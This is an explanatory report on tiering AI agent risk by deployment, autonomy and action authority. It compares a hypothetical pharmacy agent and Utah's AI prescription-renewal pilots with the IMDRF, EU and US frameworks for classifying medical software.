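# Classifying AI agent risk by deployment and action authority rather than by model

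## What is being classified: a model, an agent or a deployment

Risk classification means sorting products by the harm they could do, so that regulators can set stricter requirements for dangerous products than for harmless ones. Regulators have long done this for medical devices, including software. AI agents, which can buy things, change databases and send orders, could be classified in the same way, but it is less obvious what to classify. The same trained model may be used in one program that tidies up notes and in another that orders drugs. A regulator can assign a risk tier to the model or to each use of it, and the two approaches will often put the same software in different tiers.

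### One model in a pharmacy

A *model* is the trained AI network before anyone gives it tools, data or a task. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools so that it can take steps towards a goal, not only produce text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more models and acts within an environment. A *deployment* is one installation of an agent, with its setting, users, data, tools and permissions.

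Suppose a pharmacy uses one model in three ways:

- **A.** The model reads patients' notes and writes summaries for the pharmacist.
- **B.** The model goes through requests for repeat prescriptions and recommends which to renew. A pharmacist approves each renewal before it goes out.
- **C.** The model renews the prescriptions itself.

Now suppose the model overlooks a line in the notes saying that a patient has started a second drug that interacts badly with the first. In A, the summary omits the second drug, and the pharmacist may notice this on opening the record. In B, the pharmacist receives a bad recommendation and is the last person able to stop it. In C, the patient collects the tablets. The same model makes the same mistake in all three cases, but the safeguards between the mistake and the patient differ.

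Two properties of the deployment account for most of that change. *Autonomy* is how far an agent proceeds without a person directing, approving or watching each step. *Action authority* is the set of actions that an agent has both the permission and the technical means to take, such as reading, writing, paying or prescribing. The two can vary independently. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised, so it has high autonomy but very little action authority. The distinction matters in practice for case B, which a developer can build in two ways. The agent may have no connection to the ordering system, so the pharmacist has to enter each renewal. Or it may have the same connection as in C but wait for a click, so that changing one setting turns B into C.

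Utah plans to move one deployment from B to C in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the doctor reviews it afterwards, and from then on doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10%. Seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first stage. Doctronic's own doctors had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other cases they asked for more information, though a second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary. The sample was small, but doctors questioned about 9% of the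 recommendations, and in the later stages they would raise such questions only after the renewal had gone to the pharmacy.

In a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians expressed concern about any AI that approves prescription renewals without a doctor's review at the time. It argued that renewals are often harder than they look, since a doctor may need to weigh new symptoms, laboratory results and drug interactions.

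### What a class or tier is for

A medical device's *risk class* corresponds to an AI agent's *risk tier*. Each determines which duties apply, who checks that the responsible company has met them, and when the check must happen, such as before sale or before anyone widens an agent's permissions. At the lowest level, the maker may only need to certify its own compliance. At higher levels, an outside body or a government agency examines the product first.

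A second pilot in Utah shows why the answer matters. Nolla Health's app issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and later check a weekly sample. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before launch. Gerke pointed out that a state can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones.

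Doctronic's system raises the same question. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. For now, a contract takes the place of a classification. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract's protections. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learnt of the agreement only after the fact. If the system had belonged to a settled class, everyone would have known beforehand who had to review it and when.

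### Model, company or deployment

A rule can apply to the model. The EU's AI Act does this for models with "high-impact capabilities". The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines these capabilities relative to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. Under a rule based only on the model, the pharmacy's A, B and C would all be in the same tier, and the duties would fall on the model's developer, who may not know about the pharmacy.

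Rules can also apply to the company that develops the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, regardless of the model or its use.

If the rule attaches to the deployment, A, B and C can receive three different tiers, and at least some of the duties fall on whoever grants the permissions. The AI Act started out close to this position. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* records that the European Commission's 2021 proposal organised its risk categories around a system's intended purpose. This is the EU's term for *intended use*, meaning what the maker says a product is for in its specifications, instructions and claims. The maker defines a product's intended use, whereas a deployment is specific to a site and depends on whoever connected the tools. The two nearly coincide for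 a packaged pharmacy program, but not for a *general-purpose agent*, which has no single intended use because the company sells it for open-ended tasks.

### Proposals to classify by autonomy and authority

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper of November 2025 that the Forum produced with the consultancy Capgemini, describes an agent along seven dimensions:

- function, the task the agent performs;
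- role, specialist or generalist;
- predictability, whether the same input always gives the same output;
- autonomy;
- authority, on a scale from read-only access to full administrative control;
- use case, the domain in which the agent works;
- environment, from simple and static to complex and changing.

The Forum's Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, stresses that autonomy and authority are design choices rather than inherent properties of a system. This is attractive to a regulator because a pharmacy that finds the duties for C too heavy can go back to B with the same model. If the tier were fixed to the model, the pharmacy would have to buy a different model to move down.

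The white paper is meant as guidance for organisations that adopt agents, not as draft law. Its sequel, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook published in May, is closer to a licensing scheme, although it is also for internal use. Under the playbook, each deployment needs its own written authorisation, which lists permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, names the people accountable, and sets out the evidence they need before release. An agent that works in two workflows may need two authorisations. Governments have also begun to write guidance. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced advice for companies on deploying agents responsibly.

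*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores twelve dimensions, including autonomy and action authority. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) keeps the model's capability as a criterion but pushes a system towards a higher tier if it runs for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, or if it works in a field such as aviation or critical infrastructure. Some people who agree that deployment matters therefore want to use it to adjust a tier suggested by capability rather than to replace capability as a criterion.

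### Four premises

The case for letting the deployment set the tier depends on four premises.

1. **The same model carries different risk in different deployments.** This is the easiest to accept. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring agents in finance and similar businesses, builds its impact scale on it. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation scores 10. These are the pharmacy's A, B and C transposed to a bank. The numbers express the designers' judgement of the worst outcome, however, and not a measured rate of harm.

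2. **A few ratings capture the difference, and different assessors apply them alike.** Besides autonomy and action authority, the obvious candidates are *reversibility* (how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action's effects) and *affected stakes* (how severe the possible harm is, how many people it reaches and whether they agreed to the risk). The Forum uses seven dimensions and TrustX twelve, so there is no settled view of which few would be enough. Agreement between assessors is no safer an assumption. Larsen places a robot vacuum cleaner in a relatively simple environment; the white paper that Larsen summarises rates the same environment as moderate. Nothing turns on it for a vacuum cleaner, but a company whose duties depended on the rating would care a good deal.

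3. **The declared use matches the real one.** A tier rests on a description, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date. A pharmacy that declares B is in effect running C if its pharmacist approves hundreds of renewals a day without opening a record, and the World Economic Forum's playbook warns that frequent checkpoints can decay into routine approval. The playbook also describes agents that employees build for themselves and that then spread from team to team. Descriptions of one system can conflict even in public: the agreement for the Utah pilot provides for doctors to review every renewal in the second stage, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of them.

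4. **The model adds little risk that the ratings miss.** Many of an organisation's agents may run on the same model, and the playbook points out that a single flaw in it could then spread to all of them at once. The Forum concludes that every deployment needs its own authorisation and monitoring. The same fact supports a different conclusion. If a thousand pharmacies each run a modest deployment of one model, each may deserve its modest tier, and yet none of those tiers reflects the chance that all thousand fail in the same week.

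Weak ratings or declarations call for better criteria and more inspection. If the fourth premise is false, neither remedy is enough, and somebody also has to classify the model.

### Why medical software is the comparison, and where it fails

Regulators have long used a similar method for medical software. They assign classes by intended use and by *decision significance*, meaning how far a decision rests on the software's output, and many of them draw on a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The pharmacy cases fit this approach well, since A informs the pharmacist's decision, B drives it and C replaces it. Makers of medical software have also had years, and good commercial reasons, to dispute their class or design around it, while agents have no comparable history.

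The comparison favours the method, though, because medicine supplies conditions that most agents lack. Doctronic's system covers about 190 drugs on a fixed list, with no controlled substances and no new prescriptions. Each patient has to pass an identity check and send a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and the system then looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database. Licensed doctors review its work, and a licensed pharmacist can refer a renewal back to them. By contrast, an office agent with an email account and a company credit card can do too many things to fit on a short list, it can affect anyone it writes to, and its user has no professional licence to lose. Ratings that work for a prescription system may work partly because of these conditions.

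The unit of classification also differs between medical devices and AI agents. A medical device generally gets its class from its maker's stated purpose and keeps that class in every hospital that buys it. An agent often gets its permissions later, from the customer, who can change them at any time. Classifying each deployment separately would require many more decisions than device regulators make, and people with less expertise would make many of them.

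Finally, medical law divides tools from practitioners. ABC News notes that in the United States the federal government traditionally regulates the technology while the states oversee the professionals, and the law reserves prescribing for people with a licence. An agent that summarises or recommends is fairly easy to class as a tool, but one that prescribes is doing a practitioner's job. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit tests for years before they may practise. Device classes are based on what a product is for and were not designed to measure that kind of competence.

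## How medical software gets its risk class

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published the grid behind many classes of medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known by its document number, N12. According to the National Law Review, an FDA official led the working group that wrote N12, and its members included industry associations and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden. APACMed (2025), a trade association for medical technology in Asia and the Pacific, notes that many countries adopt or adapt the IMDRF's frameworks in their own policies.

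N12 covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. This includes an app that diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph, but not the code that runs an infusion pump's motor or a program for booking appointments. N12's four categories rank software by its impact on patients, but they are not legal risk classes and carry no duties, because N12 is not law. The IMDRF left regulators to work out how the categories relate to their own classes.

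### Two scales and a grid

The working group first listed many things that make software more or less dangerous, including the patient's fragility, the user's reliance on the output, the user's chance of spotting a mistake, the complexity of the clinical model behind the output and the maturity of the science. It then grouped what a maker can state in a description of intended use into two factors: how significant the output is to the medical decision, and the patient's situation.

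Decision significance has three levels:

- **Inform.** The output sets out options or gathers information, and no immediate or near-term action follows from it.
- **Drive.** The output guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping a clinician towards a diagnosis, picking up early signs of disease or supporting the safe use of a drug.
- **Treat or diagnose.** The output leads to action at once or soon. It may be a diagnosis, or it may deliver therapy through a connected device or a medicinal product.

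The patient's situation also has three levels:

- **Non-serious.** The disease progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment. Accuracy is important but not critical for preventing irreversible harm.
- **Serious.** Accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to limit long-term, irreversible harm. There is normally enough time for the user to notice a wrong recommendation.
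- **Critical.** Accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The patients may be fragile, as children are, and urgency may leave the user little chance to reflect on the output.

The situation scale therefore combines the severity of the harm, its reversibility, the urgency of the decision and the vulnerability of the people affected, which a scheme for AI agents might rate separately. The two scales together determine the category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

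| Patient's situation | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Addition reproduces the whole grid. Score inform, drive, and treat or diagnose as 1, 2 and 3, and score non-serious, serious and critical as 1, 2 and 3. Then:

category = max(1, significance + situation − 2)

Software that drives a decision in a critical situation scores 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is category III. The "max" affects only software that informs a decision in a non-serious situation, raising its score from 0 to 1.

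The IMDRF published the grid, not the formula, but the formula makes some of the grid's assumptions easier to see. One step up either scale raises the category by one, except at the bottom of the grid, where the category can stay at I. A low score on one scale can also offset a high score on the other, so software that only informs decisions in a critical situation falls in category II, as does software that treats a non-serious condition. Neither scale includes an error rate, so a program that is wrong once in ten cases gets the same category as one that is wrong once in ten thousand if their makers describe the same use.

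### Rules for applying the grid

The IMDRF says that aspects outside the two factors, such as the transparency of the inputs or the technology in a particular product, "do not influence the determination of the category". They matter later, when the maker decides how to design, test and monitor the software. If a maker replaces a simple decision tree with a large AI model without changing the intended use, the category stays the same. Similarly, if a rule set an AI agent's tier by deployment alone, changing the model would not change the tier.

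N12 has further rules for products that do not fit neatly into one cell:

- If the maker describes uses in several situations, the highest resulting category applies to the product. One of N12's examples combines laboratory tests for kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the product goes into category II because others are serious.
- If lay users operate the software in a serious situation without support from specialised professionals, the situation counts as critical.
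- If a change to the software alters the maker's description of its use, the maker has to work out the category again.
- A program keeps its own category when it connects to other software or becomes a module in a larger system.

The last rule is convenient for makers of components but leaves a gap for agents. A program that only gathers information can keep its low category even when another program automatically acts on that information. Under N12, the second program should have its own category, but it would get one only if someone had described it as a medical product.

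### The grid at work

N12 describes two programs for skin lesions. One reports whether a lesion is malignant or benign based on the fractal dimension it calculates for the lesion and the surrounding skin, a measure of how irregular the pattern is. Skin cancer can kill, so the situation scores 3. The program diagnoses, so its significance also scores 3, which puts it in category IV (3 + 3 − 2 = 4). The other program takes pictures and tracks the lesion's growth to supplement the information a clinician uses to make the diagnosis. The disease is the same, so the situation still scores 3, but the significance falls to 2, which puts the program in category III.

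Both products could use the same image-analysis model. The difference between them is the maker's account of how a clinician will use the output, and N12 provides no way to check whether clinicians consult anything else.

The pharmacy's three deployments work out in the same way. Suppose the patients have a serious condition, which scores 2:

| Deployment | Decision significance | Sum | Category |
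|---|---|---|---|
| A. Summarises patients' notes | Inform (1) | 1 + 2 − 2 | I |
| B. Recommends renewals for approval | Drive (2) | 2 + 2 − 2 | II |
| C. Renews prescriptions itself | Treat or diagnose (3) | 3 + 2 − 2 | III |

If the condition were critical, A, B and C would move up to classes II, III and IV. If it were non-serious, they would be in classes I, I and II, so a summary and a recommendation would get the same class.

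Deployment C could also move from category III to category IV without any change to its code. If patients used it at home without a professional's support, the rule on lay users would reclassify the situation from serious to critical. If its maker added drugs for a critical condition to its list, the rule on multiple uses would move the whole product to category IV.

Adding up the scores is easy, but choosing them is harder, even for the people who wrote the scales. In one example, N12 puts software that diabetic patients use to calculate their own insulin doses in category II, because it drives treatment in a serious situation. But these patients are lay users, so the situation should count as critical and the category should be III, unless a doctor in the background counts as professional support, which N12 does not discuss.

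Another example is software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease. The working group placed it in category II under the criterion for software that informs decisions in a *critical* situation, but justified this by describing the condition in the terms it uses for *serious* ones. These slips suggest that people can disagree about how to classify software even with a grid of only nine cells, though they don't show how often trained assessors would disagree, since nobody was testing that.

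### Autonomy, and what else N81 adds

N12's top level covers both a program that gives a doctor a diagnosis and a program that acts on its own diagnosis, which is an important difference for AI agents. Deployment C is in category III whether a pharmacist watches every renewal go out or nobody does.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, January 2025) provides terms for the difference. It supplements N12 and also covers software inside hardware devices, which N12 does not. It lists fifteen features for makers to consider when they describe a product, in four groups: the medical problem, the context of use, the software's function and the way the software changes over time.

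One of these features is the degree of autonomy:

| Degree of autonomy | How the output affects care | Version of the pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers the output when making the decision | B |
| Supervised | The output takes effect without approval, but a user supervises and can intervene or stop the device | C, with a pharmacist watching the renewals |
| Conditionally autonomous | Some outputs take effect without a user, while others go to one | C, if it renews routine requests and refers doubtful ones |
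| Autonomous | The output takes effect without any user intervention | C, working alone |

The table follows the order of the IMDRF's list in N81, which runs from least to most autonomous when read from the bottom up. This order does not necessarily match the order of risk. A pharmacist who has to decide the hardest tenth of requests may prevent more harm than one who passively monitors every renewal.

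Utah's prescription pilot shows where the definitions need more detail. The system is non-autonomous only while doctors approve renewals in advance. Once doctors review renewals afterwards, they can intervene only if the patient hasn't yet collected the drug. In the final stage, they review monthly samples, which is too late for most of the patients sampled, although a doctor who found a pattern of errors might still get the system switched off. Since N81 counts a user's ability to "intervene or stop the device" as supervision, a company could plausibly describe all the later stages as supervised. A tier based on this scale would need to specify when the user must be able to intervene, such as before the drug reaches the patient.

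In the IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy, software searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician those whose estimated likelihood of having it is above a threshold. The clinician reviews these patients but does not see the others, so the software alone decides the negative results. The IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. Deployment B could have the same problem. If the pharmacist sees only the requests that the agent recommends for renewal, patients whom it wrongly passes over may go without their tablets, and the record of approvals will not show these errors.

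#### Identical products, different devices

N81 also states that two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices. Its examples show how much the context can change:

- A program offers a therapeutic experience to relieve pain. For cancer patients who also take painkillers, it is an addition to other treatment. For arthritis patients who cannot take other pain relief, it is the only treatment, so its failure leaves them with nothing.
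- A program displays trends from a heart-failure patient's wearable monitor. If only the patient sees them, the patient has to recognise a warning sign and call a doctor. If a clinician sees them too, someone with training can respond, although the maker then has to make the display clear to two very different audiences.
- A program measures tremor in patients with Parkinson's disease. Its data may come from a regulated medical device or from a consumer wearable, and in the second case the maker may have no control over changes to the sensor.

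This comes close to classifying by deployment, but the risk class still depends on the context the maker intends rather than on how each customer uses the product.

#### Assuming that the software fails

Risk managers usually combine the probability of harm with its severity. For software, that probability depends on how likely the software is to fail and how likely a failure is to injure someone. The IMDRF notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the likelihood of software failure and suggests setting it to 1, which means assuming the software will fail and assessing the consequences.

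Assuming that the software will fail favours classification by deployment, because the model's accuracy does not count at this stage. The assumption also excludes evidence that is sometimes available and that a regulator might reasonably want to use, such as tests of how often a prescription model agrees with doctors. A harder problem for agents is that someone still has to list the ways the software might fail. A program that produces a dose fails by giving a wrong, late or missing number, but an agent with tools could fail through any action its permissions allow, including some that its maker never considered.

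N81 also recommends deciding the category before the maker adds risk controls, so that it reflects the underlying danger. If a pharmacist's approval is part of the agent's intended use, it makes the agent non-autonomous and lowers the estimated risk from the start, but if it is a safeguard added to an agent that could otherwise renew prescriptions by itself, it should not affect the category. N81 lists autonomy among the product's features, which favours treating approval as part of the intended use, but treating it as a safeguard seems more accurate where a single setting removes the approval step.

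N81 does not offer a new grid in place of N12's. The IMDRF doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful, and N81 lists fifteen features without giving them fixed weights. These features include whether users can understand the software's logic and whether the software retrains itself, so N81 includes technology in the assessment of risk, whereas N12 kept it out of the risk category. Each regulator decides how much the technology should count.

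### Rule 11 in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, is the binding law in the EU. Its Article 51 divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The European Commission labels these classes low, low to medium, medium to high, and high risk.

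An annex contains 22 classification rules and instructions for applying them. A device's intended purpose determines which rules apply. Software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class, while independent software is classified on its own. If several rules fit, the strictest one applies. The main rule for medical software, as the Finnish regulator Fimea explains, is Rule 11, which has three parts.

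1. **Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa.** It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
2. **Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa.** It moves up to IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
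3. **All other software is in class I.**

The first part resembles N12 in that the class rises with the harm a decision may cause, but it lacks N12's scale for distinguishing software that informs the decision from software that drives it. Both of N12's skin programs appear to belong in class III, because a missed cancer may cause death whether the software made the diagnosis or supplied part of the evidence.

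The pharmacy's A and B also get the same class, assuming that A's summaries have a medical purpose and the pharmacist uses them when deciding on renewals. Both are in class IIb if a wrong renewal may cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it may cause death. The rule refers to what a decision "may cause" and sets no minimum probability.

Deployment C fits the wording less well because it makes the decision itself, while Rule 11 describes software that provides information for decisions. A very literal reading could put C under the third part, in class I, below the program that only summarises notes. A regulator is unlikely to accept that result, and it is more sensible to class C at least as high as B. The poor fit shows that the drafters had decision support in mind.

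Rule 22 takes autonomy into account more clearly. It places in class III any active therapeutic device whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The European Union's examples are closed-loop systems, which measure something in the body and adjust the treatment themselves, and automated defibrillators. An agent that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy works on a similar principle, but it would not obviously count as a therapeutic device.

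Rule 11 still has its original wording. Amendments that took effect on 19 July 2026 concern exemptions for implants and class III devices, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. The Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in December 2025, but Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, described the reform package as still under debate in September 2026. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the latest version of the official guidance on classifying software, which helps makers interpret the current rule but does not bind them.

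#### What each class requires

Makers in every class have to compile technical documentation, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. Article 52 of the European Union's regulation determines how much outside checking a device needs. A *notified body*, a private organisation designated by a member state, checks higher-class devices before sale. Under *self-declaration*, the maker certifies conformity itself, with no outside check before sale.

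| Class | Usual route to market for software |
|---|---|
| I | Self-declaration |
| IIa | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the documentation for a sample of devices, at least one from each broad category |
| IIb | The same audit, with a sample from each narrower group of similar devices |
| III | The same audit, with an examination of the documentation for every device |

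There are exceptions, such as class I devices with a measuring function, which need a notified body to check the measurement. Reporting duties also increase with the class. Makers of IIa devices update their safety reports when necessary and at least every two years, while makers of IIb and III devices do so at least once a year.

The largest step is from class I to class IIa, because an outside examiner, called a notified body, must assess class IIa software. N12 puts deployment A in its lowest category for a serious condition. But under Rule 11, software is at least class IIa if clinicians use its information to decide on treatment, so A needs a notified body.

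### The American classes

The United States has three classes, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines them by the controls that a device needs:

- **Class I** devices are safe and effective enough under general controls, which apply to all devices. Makers register with the FDA, list their products, follow manufacturing and labelling rules and report serious problems. Most of these devices need no FDA review before sale.
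- **Class II** devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or particular tests. The maker usually submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **Class III** devices support or sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health or may present an unreasonable risk, and the other controls are not enough to assure safety and effectiveness. They generally need premarket approval, for which the maker has to provide evidence about the device itself.

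N12 categories rank software by its possible impact, and assessors following N81 leave controls out at first. American classes instead depend on which controls would be sufficient, so a device that could do considerable harm may stay in class II if regulators know how to test it.

The FDA assigns classes to types of device, and a new product can join an existing type only if it has the same intended use. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A product that matches no existing type goes into class III automatically, unless the FDA reclassifies it, which it can do through a procedure called De Novo. A new kind of model could therefore affect the regulatory route even when the intended use is familiar. American law combines classification by use with a limited check on technology, and anyone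 who wants risk tiers for AI agents to account for the model as well as the deployment could use it as a precedent.

### Four criteria for leaving device law

Some clinical software never reaches a class, because Congress has removed it from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance of 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is not binding, but it tells companies when they can expect the FDA to take an interest. Software has to meet all four criteria:

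1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

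The first two criteria concern inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses such a pattern remains a device. The FDA treats N12's diagnostic skin program as a device partly because it analyses an image, and a clinician's review would not change that. The type of data can therefore decide whether software is a device before anyone considers the stakes or the software's authority to act.

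#### Single recommendations

The third criterion requires software to support a doctor's decision rather than direct it. The software may list treatment options, even in ranked order, but it fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. Taken strictly, this would penalise software for recommending one treatment when only one makes sense.

The FDA handles the problem through enforcement discretion. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. It gives the example of a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The software is still legally a device. Because this is a policy and not a statutory exclusion, the agency can change it more easily.

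#### Urgency and automation bias

A doctor's sign-off alone does not satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the maker explain the software's purpose, inputs, development and validation in plain language, and show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. One program in the guidance uses clinical studies to rank treatments for depression. It remains a device because the user cannot see the full studies or tell which of them best match the patient. Transparency does not affect software's N12 category, but it can determine whether US device law applies.

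The software also fails the criterion if the decision is time-critical, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An estimate of a patient's future cardiovascular risk can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it is a prediction for the next 24 hours. An alarm for stroke or sepsis also remains a device.

The FDA connects this rule to *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The agency believes urgency makes the bias worse. Its guidance cites a single 2004 conference paper for this, although experimenters have since studied the bias in many settings.

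The rule accounts for the urgency of a decision better than for the workload of the person making it. Deployment B is not time-critical because a repeat prescription can usually wait an hour, even if the pharmacist has to get through the queue quickly. The guidance's examples of acceptable software assume that the professional will have enough time and training, which depends on the workplace rather than the product.

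#### Software for patients

The third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals, so decision support software for patients or caregivers remains a device. The FDA may decide not to enforce device rules for some of this software under other policies, including one for low-risk wellness products.

Both the guidance and N12 include the insulin calculator, with nearly the same description. Under the guidance, it fails the third criterion because patients use it, and the fourth because it supports time-critical decisions. The IMDRF had placed it in category II because the condition is *not* normally time-critical. The two documents serve different purposes, but the difference between them here is factual. Under the IMDRF's definitions, greater urgency could have raised the calculator's category.

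### The pharmacy under three systems

The FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals, so the criteria can apply to the pharmacy's agent. Deployment A looks like the patient summaries in the agency's list of acceptable functions. It can stay outside device law if the pharmacist can trace the summary back to the notes.

Deployment B's status is less certain. If it sets out several reasonable options, such as renewing, changing the dose or asking for a test, it may also fall outside the law's scope. If it recommends only a renewal, the outcome depends on whether any other option would be clinically appropriate. Deployment C replaces the professional's judgement and fails the third and fourth criteria. Doctronic's argument that such a system practises medicine would be a separate defence, since the criteria do not exempt the system.

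The following table assumes a serious condition and a wrong renewal that could cause at least a serious deterioration in the patient's health.

| Deployment | N12 category | EU class, on the wording of Rule 11 | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Summarises | I | IIb or III | Not a device, if the pharmacist can review the basis |
| B. Recommends | II | IIb or III | Not a device, a device without enforcement, or a regulated device |
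| C. Renews | III | Probably at least the same as B | A device, in a class that depends on comparable products |

Changing the setting that turns B into C therefore has very different legal consequences under each framework. Under N12, the agent rises by one category. In the EU, its class may stay the same, because Rule 11 already classifies B by the worst result a bad decision could have. In the United States, the agent could go from no device regulation to class III if the FDA found no comparable product and did not reclassify it.

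## Disputes over the class of medical software

Setting an agent's tier by its deployment works only if competent people who apply the same criteria to the same product usually choose the same tier. Medical software is a good test because makers, notified bodies, national authorities and courts all apply the EU's Rule 11 to it, and a good deal of money depends on the class it is given.

The complaints about Rule 11 mix two faults. Assessors may put the same product in different classes, which makes the rule unreliable. Or they may agree on a class that is too high for the danger, in which case the rule is reliable but too strict. Only unreliability counts against the premise that different assessors apply the ratings in the same way.

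### The complaint that class I is nearly empty

Rule 11 places software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which leaves little for class I. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the rule's broad wording has often pushed products into class IIa or IIb when people had expected a lower class, and the EU's own evaluation found some "unnecessary up-classification". COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy, health IT and electromedical companies, goes further and argues that the rule has almost eliminated class I software, in its position paper of 22 April 2026, *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*.

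Other groups agree at least in part. In *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom calls for a rule that prevents systematic up-classification. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine, whose members use the products, supports strong regulation but considers certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software (EANM, 2026). Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* presents the contrary view in its headline, though the article accepts that companies find the rule hard to apply.

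Most of these complaints are about how strict the rule is. When nearly all software needs a notified body, assessors have few chances to disagree about whether a particular product does. COCIR partly concedes this. It describes the unclear distinction between software that informs a decision and software that drives one as tolerable under the current rule, because both kinds have usually needed a notified body.

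There is also evidence of real inconsistency in certification. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports "diverging practices across the EU". The EU had designated 51 notified bodies under the Medical Device Regulation by then, and the Commission's evaluation attributes some of the divergence to the slow and fragmented way member states appoint and supervise them. Better wording in Rule 11 would not fix that part of the problem.

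### The Commission's new rule, clause by clause

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a replacement for Rule 11. RAPS reports that an official told a meeting the proposal was meant to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid up-classification.

The new rule would cover software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves diagnosis, treatment, prevention, monitoring or a similar purpose. It starts from class I. The software moves to a higher class if its output is for a disease or condition that fits one of these descriptions:

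- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of causing a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation is also in this class.
- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation. Software that drives clinical management in a serious situation, or informs it in a serious or critical one, is also in this class.

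An assessor would therefore decide first how serious the patient's situation is, then whether the output informs or drives clinical management, and then look for every description that fits. If several fit, the annex's general instructions require the highest class.

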